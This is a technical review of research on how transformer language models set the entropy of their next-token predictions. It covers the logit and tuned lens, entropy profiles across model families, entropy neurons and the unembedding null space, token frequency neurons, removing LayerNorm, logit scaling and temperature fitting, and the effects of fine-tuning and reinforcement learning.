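TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A × h + b)

The matrix A converts the layer's vectors into the last layer's coordinate system, and the vector b corrects for the bias. Training adjusts only A and b, minimising the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final one. On Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth, and its readings varied less between separately trained copies of a model.

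The tuned lens's entropy isn't quite the model's uncertainty at a given layer either. The lens shows how well a single linear step can predict the final distribution from that layer, and the trained translator may use information that the model itself uses only later. The studies of entropy profiles described below all use the plain logit lens, so their values are more trustworthy for late layers than for early ones.

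### Profiles by model family

In *Entropy-Lens*, revised in February 2026, Ali and colleagues compared the entropy profiles of 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, ranging from 100 million to 9 billion parameters. Each profile is an average over 32 tokens the model generated from a blank prompt. In GPT models, entropy started high and fell gradually. In Llama models, it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell again near the final layer.

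Models in the same family have different numbers of layers, but their entropy profiles lined up closely when the researchers plotted them against relative depth, where 0 is the first layer and 1 is the last. The models grouped by family rather than by size on a two-dimensional map that places similar profiles close together.

The grouping is real, but the profiles also carry some information about size. Ali and colleagues tested a simple classifier that labels each profile by its nearest neighbours. It identified which of four families a model belonged to with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances misses and false alarms) of 98 out of 100, and which of four size classes with a score of 96. The scores hardly varied between random splits of the data. That would be impossible if each test half had contained only six profiles, so the same models must have appeared in both the training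 and the test half. A classifier could get both labels right by recognising each of the 12 models individually, so the scores don't show that it could place a new Llama model in the right family.

Entropy profiles also depend on the prompt. The researchers gave Gemma-2-2B-it short stories with instructions to continue the story, count its words or state its main idea. A classifier told the three tasks apart with an AUROC of 0.90 using the whole profile, but only 0.77 using just the final-layer entropies. So final-layer entropy varies with the task, but much of what distinguishes the tasks is in earlier layers.

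Ali and colleagues say they don't know which parts of the architecture or training cause a particular entropy profile. Their comparison could hardly show this, because the model families differ in architecture, training data and vocabulary at once. Finding the cause would require comparing models that differ in only one respect.

### What the rises and falls do

Ali and colleagues call a rise in entropy from one layer to the next "expansion" and a fall "pruning". They interpret expansion as the model having more candidates for the next token. To check this, they counted the top tokens needed to reach 60% of the probability at each layer. In four Llama and Gemma models, the rank correlation between changes in entropy and changes in this count was between 0.74 and 0.88. Neighbouring layers also shared many of their candidates, so a fall in entropy usually means that the set of candidates shrinks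 but otherwise stays much the same.

The researchers then tested whether accuracy depends more on the layers where entropy rises or on those where it falls. For each MMLU question, they found the layers with the largest rises and those with the largest falls, then reran the model without one group or the other. They skipped between 10% and 50% of the layers, and skipped random layers for comparison. In both Llama models tested, skipping only the layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. Skipping the rises also hurt accuracy more than skipping the falls in three of the four Gemma models. The opposite was true for the fourth, Gemma2-2B-it, and the researchers can't explain why.

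A simpler possible explanation for the Llama result is that the models failed because they lost an early layer, not because they lost an expansion phase. Llama profiles start low and rise to a plateau, so the layer with the largest rise is probably near the beginning. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models and swapped neighbouring ones. After most of these changes, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, but deleting the first layer wrecked the predictions and left them with very high entropy. Skipping random layers doesn't rule out this explanation, because it controls for the number of missing layers but not their position.

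### How late layers finish the prediction

Lad and colleagues propose that transformers work in four overlapping stages. The first layers join tokens into words and names, and the next layers build information about the context. In the second half of the network, many components together push the prediction towards plausible next tokens. The last few layers adjust the resulting distribution, a stage the researchers call residual sharpening.

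Their evidence comes from running 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families on a million tokens of text. They used the logit lens to measure the KL divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one, and they also counted prediction neurons and suppression neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active it is, and multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix gives its effect on every logit. Prediction neurons strongly raise the logits of a few tokens and have little effect on most others, while suppression neurons strongly lower the logits of a few.

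In the first half of the network, the distribution came hardly any closer to its final form. It began to approach that form around the midpoint, as prediction neurons appeared. These neurons were most common at about 85% of the depth and then became rarer, but the distribution kept moving towards its final form, in some models even faster than before. Suppression neurons were most common in the last layers, where they outnumbered prediction neurons. Lad and colleagues infer that suppression neurons help finish the prediction.

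Suppression can flatten a distribution as well as sharpen it. The three tokens in the worked example, with logits 2, 1 and 0, have an entropy of 0.83 nats. Removing the third token lowers the entropy to 0.58, but lowering the top token's logit by 1 raises it to 1.02. Both effects seem to occur in practice. In some Pythia models, entropy rose again in the final layers, which Lad and colleagues take as a sign that these layers tone down overconfident predictions.

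The measurements are stronger evidence for a change of behaviour in the second half of the network than for the role of suppression neurons. The researchers identified these neurons from their weights and linked them to the final entropy because the two change at a similar depth. They didn't test whether switching the neurons off changed the entropy. They caution that averages over a million tokens can hide different patterns for different kinds of token.

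### Where four small models end

Measuring entropy at the last layer requires no lens, so researchers can compare models there without the lens's errors. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* compares four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose plausible answers are often false. All the entropies in the table come from the last layer. "Early" and "late" refer to the first and last fifth of the generated tokens, not to layers.

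| Model | Tokens generated | Average entropy | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 360 | 0.570 | 0.865 | 0.477 |
| Gemma-3-1B-it | 133 | 0.678 | 0.508 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26 | 0.124 | 0.528 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 431 | 0.374 | 0.245 | 0.500 |

The study doesn't state the base of its logarithm, so Gemma's late entropy could be about 1 nat or 0.69 nats. The order of the models is the same either way.

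DeepSeek's late figure of 0.002 covers only about five tokens, the last fifth of a 26-token answer, while Llama's covers about 72 and Qwen's about 86. The end of a short answer can be a fixed phrase, a full stop and the end-of-text token, all easy to predict, so the low entropy may not indicate extreme confidence. Each model also continued its own answer, so the entropies reflect different texts as well as different models.

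The study's figures may come from only one question per model. TruthfulQA has 790 questions in the version used here, but the published procedure takes a single prompt. The study also reports the peak memory each model needed for its stored context. Going by the models' published dimensions, that peak is what a text of the listed length would need. Over hundreds of questions, the longest answer should have needed considerably more memory than the average one.

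Even with all 790 questions, the study would have only one model from each family, and the label "DeepSeek" is misleading because it refers to a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further. The comparison supports the modest conclusion that small models of similar size can end with very different entropies, and that entropy can rise or fall through the layers. It can't show that Gemma models in general end with high entropy, or that lower entropy makes answers more truthful.

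*When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026) is somewhat broader, covering two Llama and two Qwen models on a range of benchmarks. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had the lowest and steadiest output entropy on almost all of them. The Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, generally had higher entropy that fluctuated more, especially early in the answer, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was usually in between. This agrees with the lower average for Qwen in the small study, but the two Qwen models differed from each other, so model family alone doesn't determine entropy.

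### The depth at which entropy falls

Two models can also end with similar entropy but reach it at different depths. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (Meng, Xie and Chen, 2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. In the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, logit-lens entropy dropped below 2.5 nats by layer 10 of 28, while in the reinforcement-learned version it stayed above 5 nats until somewhere between layers 15 and 20. DeepSeek-Math-7B showed the same pattern with a smaller gap.

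Meng and colleagues describe the later fall as a longer phase of deliberation, but the evidence is thin. Their full set of curves covers only problems that the reinforcement-learned model got right and the base model got wrong, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the difference between successful and failed attempts. The logit lens also depends on how a model stores information, so reinforcement learning may have changed the form of the middle-layer vectors without making the model uncertain for longer. Repeating the comparison with a tuned lens would help distinguish these explanations.

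The researchers turned the observation into a method for choosing answers from a base model. For each token, they check the entropy at every fourth layer. The token's collapse depth is the first of these layers where the entropy is 0.25 nats or less, or the last layer if it never gets that low. They divide each collapse depth by the number of layers and average over the text to get a value D between 0 and 1. In a 28-layer model, three tokens with collapse depths of 12, 20 and 28 give a D of 0.71.

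The rule for tokens that never reach 0.25 nats gives a token whose entropy is still 2 nats at the end the same depth as one that becomes nearly certain at the last layer. D therefore increases with final-layer entropy as well as with the depth at which entropy falls.

D alone predicts correctness only weakly. Meng and colleagues sampled 16 solutions for each of 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH500). Of the solutions with the lowest D, 17% were correct, compared with 41% of those with the highest. The AUROC was about 0.6.

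They therefore combine D with the probability that the model gives to the whole text. The score of a text x is

S(x) = 4 × ln p(x) + 5 × D(x)

Using only the first term gives power sampling, an existing method that sharpens the distribution over whole texts. The sampler generates part of a solution, picks a random point in it and regenerates everything after that point. It then accepts or rejects the new version with a probability that depends on the two scores. It repeats this up to 160 times per solution. Measuring D added about 9% to the running time.

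The table shows the percentage of correct answers for power sampling without the depth term, power sampling with it, and a version of each model trained with reinforcement learning that gives a single answer. DeepMind500 is a second set of mathematics problems, HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Method | MATH500 | DeepMind500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
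|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Without depth | 70.6 | 53.7 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| | With depth | 72.8 | 57.3 | 76.9 | 39.3 |
| | Reinforcement-learned | 74.0 | 59.8 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Without depth | 74.8 | 57.4 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | With depth | 76.7 | 61.9 | 61.8 | 42.6 |
| | Reinforcement-learned | 78.5 | 63.2 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Without depth | 42.4 | 30.7 | 47.0 | 34.5 |
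| | With depth | 47.5 | 33.6 | 50.8 | 39.2 |
| | Reinforcement-learned | 49.2 | 35.2 | 52.4 | 33.3 |

Adding the depth term improved all twelve results, by a median of about 4 points. The base models with the depth term still scored slightly lower on mathematics than the models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, but they scored higher on GPQA. The comparison favours the base models because they had many attempts at each answer.

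It is less clear that the gains come from collapse depth. Power-SMC, a different way of sampling from the same sharpened distribution, uses no information from inside the network. The depth method beat it by less than 2 points in eleven of the twelve cases, which is within the researchers' stated error of about 1.9 points for a 500-question test. The depth method's largest gain was on HumanEval, from 62.2 to 76.9, but Power-SMC reached 76.1 on the same test.

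The size of the term raises the same doubt. A difference of 0.1 in D changes the score by 0.5, which makes one of two otherwise equally probable texts about 1.6 times as likely as the other. Meng and colleagues argue that such small preferences add up over many attempts. They also write that the gains grow with the gap between base and reinforcement-learned models, with almost none for DeepSeek-Math-7B. But in their results that model gained 2.9 to 5.1 points over power sampling, slightly more on average than Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

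The choice of layers seems to matter. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 76.6% of problems when the sampler used only layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, almost the same as with all seven usual layers. With layers 1 to 4 it solved 72.8%, less than with no depth term. The logit lens is also least reliable at these early layers.

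## How the last layer makes the distribution sharper or flatter

The last few layers of a transformer mostly adjust a prediction that earlier layers have formed. One simple adjustment is to multiply all the logits by the same positive number c. This changes the entropy but keeps the tokens in the same order, just as dividing by a temperature of 1/c would.

With scaled logits, the probability of token i is exp(c z_i) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(c z_j) over all tokens. So −ln p_i equals ln Z − c z_i, and averaging over the tokens gives

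H = ln Z − c × E[z]

where E[z] is the average logit, weighted by the probabilities. As c increases, ln Z grows at the rate E[z], and E[z] itself grows at the rate Var(z), the variance of the logits under the same weights. The two E[z] terms cancel, which leaves

dH/dc = −c × Var(z)

Increasing c therefore lowers the entropy unless all the logits are equal. As c approaches zero, the entropy approaches its maximum of ln N. If a single token has the highest logit, the entropy approaches zero as c grows.

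### How a longer vector makes the logits smaller

A model has no separate setting for c, but its final normalisation can have the same effect. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) writes RMSNorm as

RMSNorm(x) = γ × √d × x / ‖x‖

where d is the number of components in the vector x, ‖x‖ is its length and γ is the learned gain, which multiplies each component separately. Before the gain, the result always has length √d, however long x was. If part of x lies along directions that the unembedding matrix ignores, that part takes up some of the fixed length and leaves less for the part that produces the logits.

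Suppose there are two tokens with a logit gap of 3, and the whole vector contributes to that gap. The top token then has a probability of 0.953, and the entropy is 0.19 nats. Now a neuron adds a component of the same length at a right angle to the original vector, in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to zero. The vector becomes √2 times as long. Normalisation shrinks it back to its original length, which divides the original component by √2 and reduces the logit gap from 3 to about 2.12.

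| Length of ignored part, relative to useful part | Logit gap | Top probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.953 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 2.68 | 0.936 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 2.12 | 0.893 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 0.793 | 0.51 |

Whether the flatter distribution is better depends on how often the top token is right. When the ignored part is as long as the useful one, flattening raises the log loss by 0.06 nats if the top token comes next and lowers it by 0.81 nats if the less likely token does. Flattening therefore lowers the average loss if the less likely token comes next more than about 7% of the time.

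An ignored part one-tenth as long as the useful part shrinks the logits by only 0.5%. A neuron has more effect if the vector already has a long ignored part. If that part is as long as the useful one, lengthening it by a tenth shrinks the logits by about 5%. Shortening it by a tenth enlarges them by about 5%, which sharpens the distribution.

In models with LayerNorm, the match with temperature isn't exact. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives the logit of token t as

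z_t = (u_t · h) / σ(h) + w_t · b

where h is the final residual-stream vector, σ(h) is the scale that normalisation divides by, w_t is the token's row in the unembedding matrix, and u_t is that row after absorbing the gain and the subtraction of the mean. The last term comes from LayerNorm's learned bias b. As *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) notes for GPT-2, this term gives each token a fixed offset that doesn't depend on the input.

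A longer vector shrinks the first term of each logit but not the offset from the normalization bias, so the order of the tokens can change. Suppose two tokens get 3 and 2 from the first term and have offsets of 0 and 0.8. Their logits are 3 and 2.8. Dividing the first term by about 1.41 changes the logits to 2.12 and 2.21, which puts the second token ahead. RMSNorm has no bias, so the order can't change this way in models that use it.

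### How researchers identified entropy neurons

Entropy neurons are last-layer neurons that change the scale of the logits in this way. They belong to the layer's MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. Like other neurons, each adds a fixed output vector, scaled by its activation.

In 2023, Katz and Belinkov noticed that some GPT-2 neurons have very long output vectors that hardly interact with the unembedding matrix, and speculated that these neurons add a constant bias. Gurnee and colleagues independently found the same neurons in 2024 and named them entropy neurons. They showed that artificially raising the activation of these neurons changed the output entropy more than raising that of other neurons.

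Stolfo and colleagues set out to explain how these neurons work. To find them in GPT-2 Small, they compared each neuron's output vector w with every token's row in the unembedding matrix and computed

LogitVar(w) = Var(cosine similarity between w and each token's row)

with the variance taken over the whole vocabulary. A low value means that the neuron changes all the logits by nearly the same amount, and the softmax ignores such a change. They picked out six neurons with a low variance and a long output vector. Training usually includes weight decay, which penalises large weights, so a long vector with no use should have shrunk. The researchers concluded that these neurons probably matter in some way other than by changing the logits directly.

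They tested this by replacing a neuron's activation with its average over many texts, a procedure called mean ablation. The total effect is the average absolute change in log loss when the model runs normally after the replacement. The direct effect is the same change when the researchers hold the LayerNorm denominator at its original value. The share of the effect that passes through normalisation is then

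1 − direct effect / total effect

In the two-token example, a neuron that supplies the ignored component acts only through normalisation. It has no direct effect, because the gap stays at 3 when the denominator is held fixed.

Stolfo and colleagues measured the total and direct effects on 25,600 tokens of web text. The two did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but the total effect was much larger for the six entropy neurons. In some cases, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

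### The effective null space

The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors that it maps to zero. GPT-2's unembedding matrix has far more outputs than inputs, so it could preserve everything in its input vector. It is therefore surprising that a neuron with a long output vector has so little direct effect on the logits.

Stolfo and colleagues computed the singular value decomposition of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix. This splits the 768-dimensional space into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how strongly the matrix scales it. The singular values fall sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th direction. The last dozen or so directions form what the researchers call an effective null space, and the six entropy neurons add their output almost entirely along them.

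The researchers then computed what fraction of each neuron's output vector lies in this space. In GPT-2 Small, the neurons with the largest fractions also had the largest share of their effect passing through normalisation. LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm, has a similar group of neurons. When the researchers ablated LLaMA2's last-layer neurons one at a time over 4,000 tokens, those in this group changed the entropy considerably but rarely changed the top token.

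GPT-2 Medium, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and two Pythia models (410M and 1B) showed the same pattern, though its strength varied. About 80% of the entropy neurons' effect passed through normalisation in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, compared with 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma, so the name "entropy neuron" fits the first three models much better.

Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout is one reason for the difference. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which encourages the network to store information redundantly. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training used dropout on the residual stream. The version with dropout generally had smaller singular values, and the difference was greatest for about the ten smallest. This supports a link between dropout and the null space in one small model. The comparison doesn't test whether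 dropout also produces more or stronger entropy neurons.

However, changes along the directions with small singular values can affect the ranking. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. For each text, Xu took the part of the final vector along the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values and replaced it with its average over other texts. For comparison, Xu also made random changes of the same length. The changes along the smallest directions moved the logits less than the random ones, but on average they changed the predicted distribution and the log loss several times as much.

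The explanation is that a singular value counts all tokens equally, whereas a prediction depends on a few. For small changes, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is about

½ × Var(change in logits)

with each token weighted by its probability. Xu gives the example of "She poured the milk into the", where "cup" and "glass" are both likely. If they have equal probabilities, raising one logit by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 changes the split from 50/50 to 73/27. The same change to two very improbable tokens has almost no effect. A direction can therefore have a small singular value because most of the vocabulary hardly differs along it, even if the two leading candidates do.

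Individual texts varied a lot around this average. The change along the smallest directions affected the distribution more than the random changes did in only 47% to 68% of texts, depending on the model, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss.

Xu's result limits the null-space explanation more than it contradicts it. Xu's band covers 5% of the directions, while Stolfo and colleagues used about 1% in most models. Xu also didn't test GPT-2. But the result does mean that we can't conclude from a small singular value alone that a neuron leaves the ranking unchanged. That fits the results for Pythia and Gemma, where most of the entropy neurons' effect was direct.

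### What entropy neurons do on ordinary and repeated text

To see when entropy neurons are active, Stolfo and colleagues studied one of the strongest in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in the last layer. They capped its activation at its average and compared the loss on each token with and without the cap. The neuron's activity slightly raised the loss when the model was right and prevented very high losses when it was confidently wrong. In one example, the model gave "otherapy" a high probability after "Mes", but the text continued differently, and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B showed the same pattern.

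Stolfo and colleagues describe this pattern as hedging. But the pattern alone doesn't show that the neuron is active at the right moments, because any flattening raises the loss a little when the top token is right and lowers it more when the top token is wrong. The repeated-text experiment is better evidence that the neuron's activity responds to context.

For that experiment, the researchers repeated 100 tokens of web text to make a 200-token text. Language models have induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help predict the token that followed it. GPT-2's loss and entropy both fell sharply in the second copy, and four of the six entropy neurons changed their average activation substantially.

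The researchers then limited each neuron in the second copy to its average activation in the first. Limiting neuron 2378 cut the entropy by up to 70%. The entropy was already low, so the absolute change is smaller than the percentage suggests, but a single neuron can account for much of the entropy that remains. Limiting some of the other entropy neurons raised the entropy slightly, so their normal activity sharpened the distribution.

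Artificial repetition is an extreme case. In 1,000 natural texts that each contained a repeated six-token phrase, limiting neuron 2378 cut the entropy by up to 20%. Another neuron, 2870, was active mainly on the first few tokens of a repetition, where copying is riskier. For example, if a text mentions "Mr. Smith" and later has "Mr." again, the next word may be a different name.

Stolfo and colleagues also tested whether induction heads cause the neurons' response. They forced each head to attend only to the first token of the text, as many heads do when inactive. Doing this to the most important induction head lowered neuron 2378's average activation in the second copy from about 9 to about 4. Doing it to two more heads as well brought the activation close to its level in the first copy.

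By contrast, replacing that head's output with its average over the second copies lowered the activation only from about 9 to about 8. This suggests that the neuron responds mostly to a general sign that text is repeating rather than to the particular token the head would copy. But inserting the average output in the first copy had little effect, so other components must be involved too. For five of the six neurons, the induction heads' influence seems to pass through later layers.

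### Token frequency neurons

Entropy neurons flatten a distribution towards equal probabilities for all tokens or, in a model with LayerNorm, towards the distribution set by the fixed offsets. A model's output can also become less confident by moving towards the unigram distribution, in which each token's probability is how often it occurs in text. This is a sensible fallback when the model can't predict the next token. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that control how far the output is from this distribution and named them token frequency neurons.

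The researchers mainly studied Pythia 410M because its training data is public, so they could count the tokens. When the model's entropy was higher, its output tended to be closer to the unigram distribution. They then took the logarithm of every token's frequency and subtracted the average, which gives a direction in logit space. A token frequency neuron changes the logits along this direction.

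Adding a multiple of the centred log token frequencies to the logits can reorder the tokens, unlike a change in scale. For example, suppose three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, and the third makes up 80% of all text and the others 10% each. Their centred log frequencies are −0.69, −0.69 and 1.39. Adding half of these gives logits of 1.65, 0.65 and 0.69, so the third token now ranks above the second, and the entropy rises from 0.83 to 0.98 nats.

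To identify token frequency neurons, the researchers ablated each neuron twice, once normally and once while keeping the logits' component along the frequency direction at its original value. If the second ablation changed the loss much less, most of the neuron's effect came from the frequency direction. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, some neurons have about 60% of their effect through this direction. In GPT-2 Small, however, ablating entropy neurons changed the output's distance from the unigram distribution much more than ablating token frequency neurons did.

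Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M moves the output closer to the unigram distribution by lowering the logits of common tokens and raising those of rare ones. This works because the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

The effect on entropy also depends on the text. Neuron 417 usually raised entropy on ordinary web text but lowered it in the second copy of repeated text. This is probably because suppressing common tokens flattens the distribution when the most likely token is common and sharpens it when that token is rare.

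Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that other components probably also regulate confidence. They also lack a precise definition of confidence and use entropy and distance from the unigram distribution as rough substitutes. They tested only next-token prediction, so it is unclear how much these neurons matter when a model answers questions or reasons through a problem.

### What happens without LayerNorm

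If entropy neurons work through normalisation, they should stop working in a model without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, made it possible to test this by removing LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

They replaced the denominator in each LayerNorm step with a constant, its average over many tokens. Replacing all the denominators at once ruined the model, so they replaced them one at a time and trained the model a little further after each. To separate the effect of removing LayerNorm from that of the extra training, they also trained control models for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place. The table shows the log loss, in nats, on a mixed collection of texts, excluding any with tokens absent from the fine-tuning data.

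| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The models without LayerNorm were only slightly worse than the controls, but longer training didn't close the gap.

GPT-2 Medium's three strongest entropy neurons were the same in the original model, the control and the version without LayerNorm, with the same long output vectors and low variance across the logits. In the original model, ablating any one of them raised the loss, while ablating all three lowered the entropy by over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. The effects were weaker in the control, and ablation changed neither entropy nor loss in the model without LayerNorm. This is strong evidence that, in GPT-2 Medium, these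 neurons influence the output almost entirely through normalisation.

The model without LayerNorm was also more confident. GPT-2 Medium's average entropy fell from 2.86 nats in the original to 2.53, and its expected calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the original error as 0.0019, but its own confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.)

Entropy fell by about 12%, and the loss of the entropy neurons explains only part of this drop. Ablating the three strongest neurons in the original model lowered entropy by roughly a quarter as much. Some of the difference may come from the extra training, since the 12% drop is measured against the original model, not the control. In GPT-2 XL, extra training alone lowered entropy from 2.396 to 2.358 nats, while the version without LayerNorm ended at 2.381.

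Baroni and colleagues ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in the GPT-2 Small control model, and its entropy fell to about 2.785 nats, the same as in the model without LayerNorm. But the model without LayerNorm still had a loss about 0.06 nats higher than the ablated control, which is nearly the whole loss gap between the two models in the table. Disabling these neurons can therefore explain the lower entropy but hardly any of the extra loss. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the rest of the network may handle uncertainty less well when the size of its inputs varies more.

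GPT-2 XL also behaved differently from the smaller models when the researchers ablated its entropy neurons, but the paper is unclear about how. It says that ablation made XL more confident "rather than" less, yet lower entropy in GPT-2 Medium also meant more confidence.

When nothing limits the length of the final vector, the logits can grow very large. On the unfiltered texts, the XL model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 nats, compared with 2.4 for the original, although the median hardly changed. Three of the 10,000 texts caused the increase. They contained characters such as tabs and form feeds that the fine-tuning data lacked, and the loss on some tokens reached millions of nats. A loss that large requires a logit gap in the millions, which normalisation would have prevented.

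*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) looked for entropy neurons in base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and other models. It found largely the same neurons with very similar weights, and concluded that these neurons can't explain why post-trained models differ in confidence from base models. That may be right, but similar weights are weak evidence for it, because entropy neurons can keep their weights while losing their effect. The neurons could be more or less active after post-training, and the comparison didn't measure their activation.

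### Design choices that set the scale of the logits

Entropy neurons adjust the scale from one token to the next. The typical scale depends on the model's weights and design, and some of these factors are better understood than others.

In a model with RMSNorm, doubling every component of the final normalisation's gain, γ, doubles every logit and so makes the distribution sharper. The size of the gain varies a lot between models. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that the final vector has a length of about 140 after normalisation in Llama-3.1-8B and 300 to 330 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Without the gain, both lengths would be around 60.

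That doesn't mean Qwen's logits are larger, because they depend on the gain and the unembedding matrix together. Doubling one and halving the other leaves the logits unchanged. Besides setting an overall scale, the gain scales components by different amounts. In the Gemma-2 model examined in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), it multiplies some components by more than 80 and others by almost zero, so it also affects which directions count as useful.

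The effects of several other choices on entropy are mostly conjecture. A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Cross-architectural runtime probability dynamics in transformer LLMs* names tied embeddings, weight decay and soft-capping as possible causes of differences in scale, but gives no measurements of their effects.

With tied embeddings, as in GPT-2, the same matrix embeds tokens and produces logits. The magnitude of its entries has to suit both uses, which might limit how large the logits get. The gain in the final layer norm can still compensate, so tying alone isn't enough to predict the logits' final scale.

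Weight decay should favour smaller logits, since large ones need large weights somewhere. But it competes with the log loss, which falls if the model makes its correct predictions sharper. The outcome depends on how strong the penalty is and which weights it covers, and training code often exempts the normalization gain.

Soft-capping limits each logit smoothly. With a cap of C, it replaces z with

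C × tanh(z / C)

Soft-capping always keeps the tokens in order, but unlike a temperature, it shrinks large logits proportionally more than small ones. With a cap of 30, logits of 3 and 0 keep a gap of 2.99, while the gap between logits of 20 and 17 shrinks to 2.10. The cap limits how concentrated the distribution can be, but only very loosely, since a cap of 30 still allows a gap of almost 60, which is enough to make the entropy practically zero. According to the forum reply, this limit will make soft-capped models form a group of their own.

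Some developers also add a penalty on logit size to the training loss. A common version penalises the square of ln Z, where Z is the softmax's denominator. In principle, a model can reduce this penalty without becoming less confident, because subtracting the same number from every logit changes ln Z but not the probabilities. A penalty on the gaps between logits would flatten the distribution more directly. Experiments that vary only the penalty are needed to measure how much either kind changes the final entropy.

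### Why comparisons should first fit a temperature

Because so many factors affect the scale of the logits, two models can rank the tokens identically but differ in entropy. If one model gives three tokens logits of 2, 1 and 0, and another gives them 4, 2 and 0, the second has a much lower entropy. At a temperature of 2, however, the second model's distribution is identical to the first's original distribution. Fitting one temperature to each model before comparing them removes this kind of difference.

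The forum thread gives an example of how much this can matter. Its author compared eight models with 70 million to 1.3 billion parameters, dividing a measure of how concentrated each model's distribution was by a measure of how closely its top tokens competed. GPT-2, DistilGPT-2 and Phi-1.5 had ratios between 1.6 and 2.5, while the other five had ratios below 0.1. The author first interpreted this as a difference in the models' internal dynamics. After another user suggested that it might only reflect the scale of the logits, the author fitted a temperature to each model so that all had the same average entropy. With this adjustment, GPT-2 and Phi-1.5 changed groups.

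The author then withdrew the original interpretation, and later checks still linked much of the remaining difference to temperature. This finding is worth following up but is not established, because it comes from one person's measurements of eight small models and nobody has independently repeated them.

Fitting a temperature takes little computation. One runs each model on the same texts, saves the logits, and searches for the temperature that gives the desired result. Only one temperature can produce a given target entropy, because entropy always rises with temperature.

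Adjusting the models' temperatures so that their average entropies match makes it possible to compare the shapes of their distributions, such as whether the probability outside the top token goes to one other token or to thousands of rare ones. It can't show which model is more uncertain, because it makes their averages equal. To compare uncertainty, it makes more sense to choose the temperature that gives each model the lowest log loss on held-out text, which is also a standard way to repair calibration. Any remaining differences in entropy are then less likely to come from poorly scaled logits.

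A single temperature corrects only the average, so two models can still differ on particular kinds of token. A stricter test, suggested in the forum discussion, is to group the tokens by entropy and compare the models within each group.

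## How fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change final-layer entropy

A model's final-layer entropy also depends on its post-training, the further training that turns a predictor of raw text into an assistant or a problem solver. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce chosen answers. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that score well.

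### What each kind of training rewards

Take a position where people write token A 70% of the time and token B 30% of the time, and let q be the probability the model gives to A. In pretraining, each step changes the gap between the two logits by an amount that is, on average, proportional to

0.7 − q

The push is zero once q reaches 0.7, so pretraining preserves the spread of the text.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same log loss but typically supplies one answer for each prompt. If that answer contains A, the gradient on A's logit has size 1 − q, where q is the model's probability for A, so it reaches zero only when q is 1. Whether q gets that high depends on whether the model can tell the prompts apart. If ten similar prompts have seven answers with A and three with B, a model that treats the prompts alike minimises the loss by giving A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, while a model that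 has memorised all ten minimises it by giving each recorded token a probability of 1. Memorising is easier when the dataset is small and the model trains on it many times.

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a program checks each answer and gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose A is right on 70% of questions of some kind and B on the other 30%. The average reward is 0.3 + 0.4q, and the push on the logit gap is proportional to

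0.4 × q × (1 − q)

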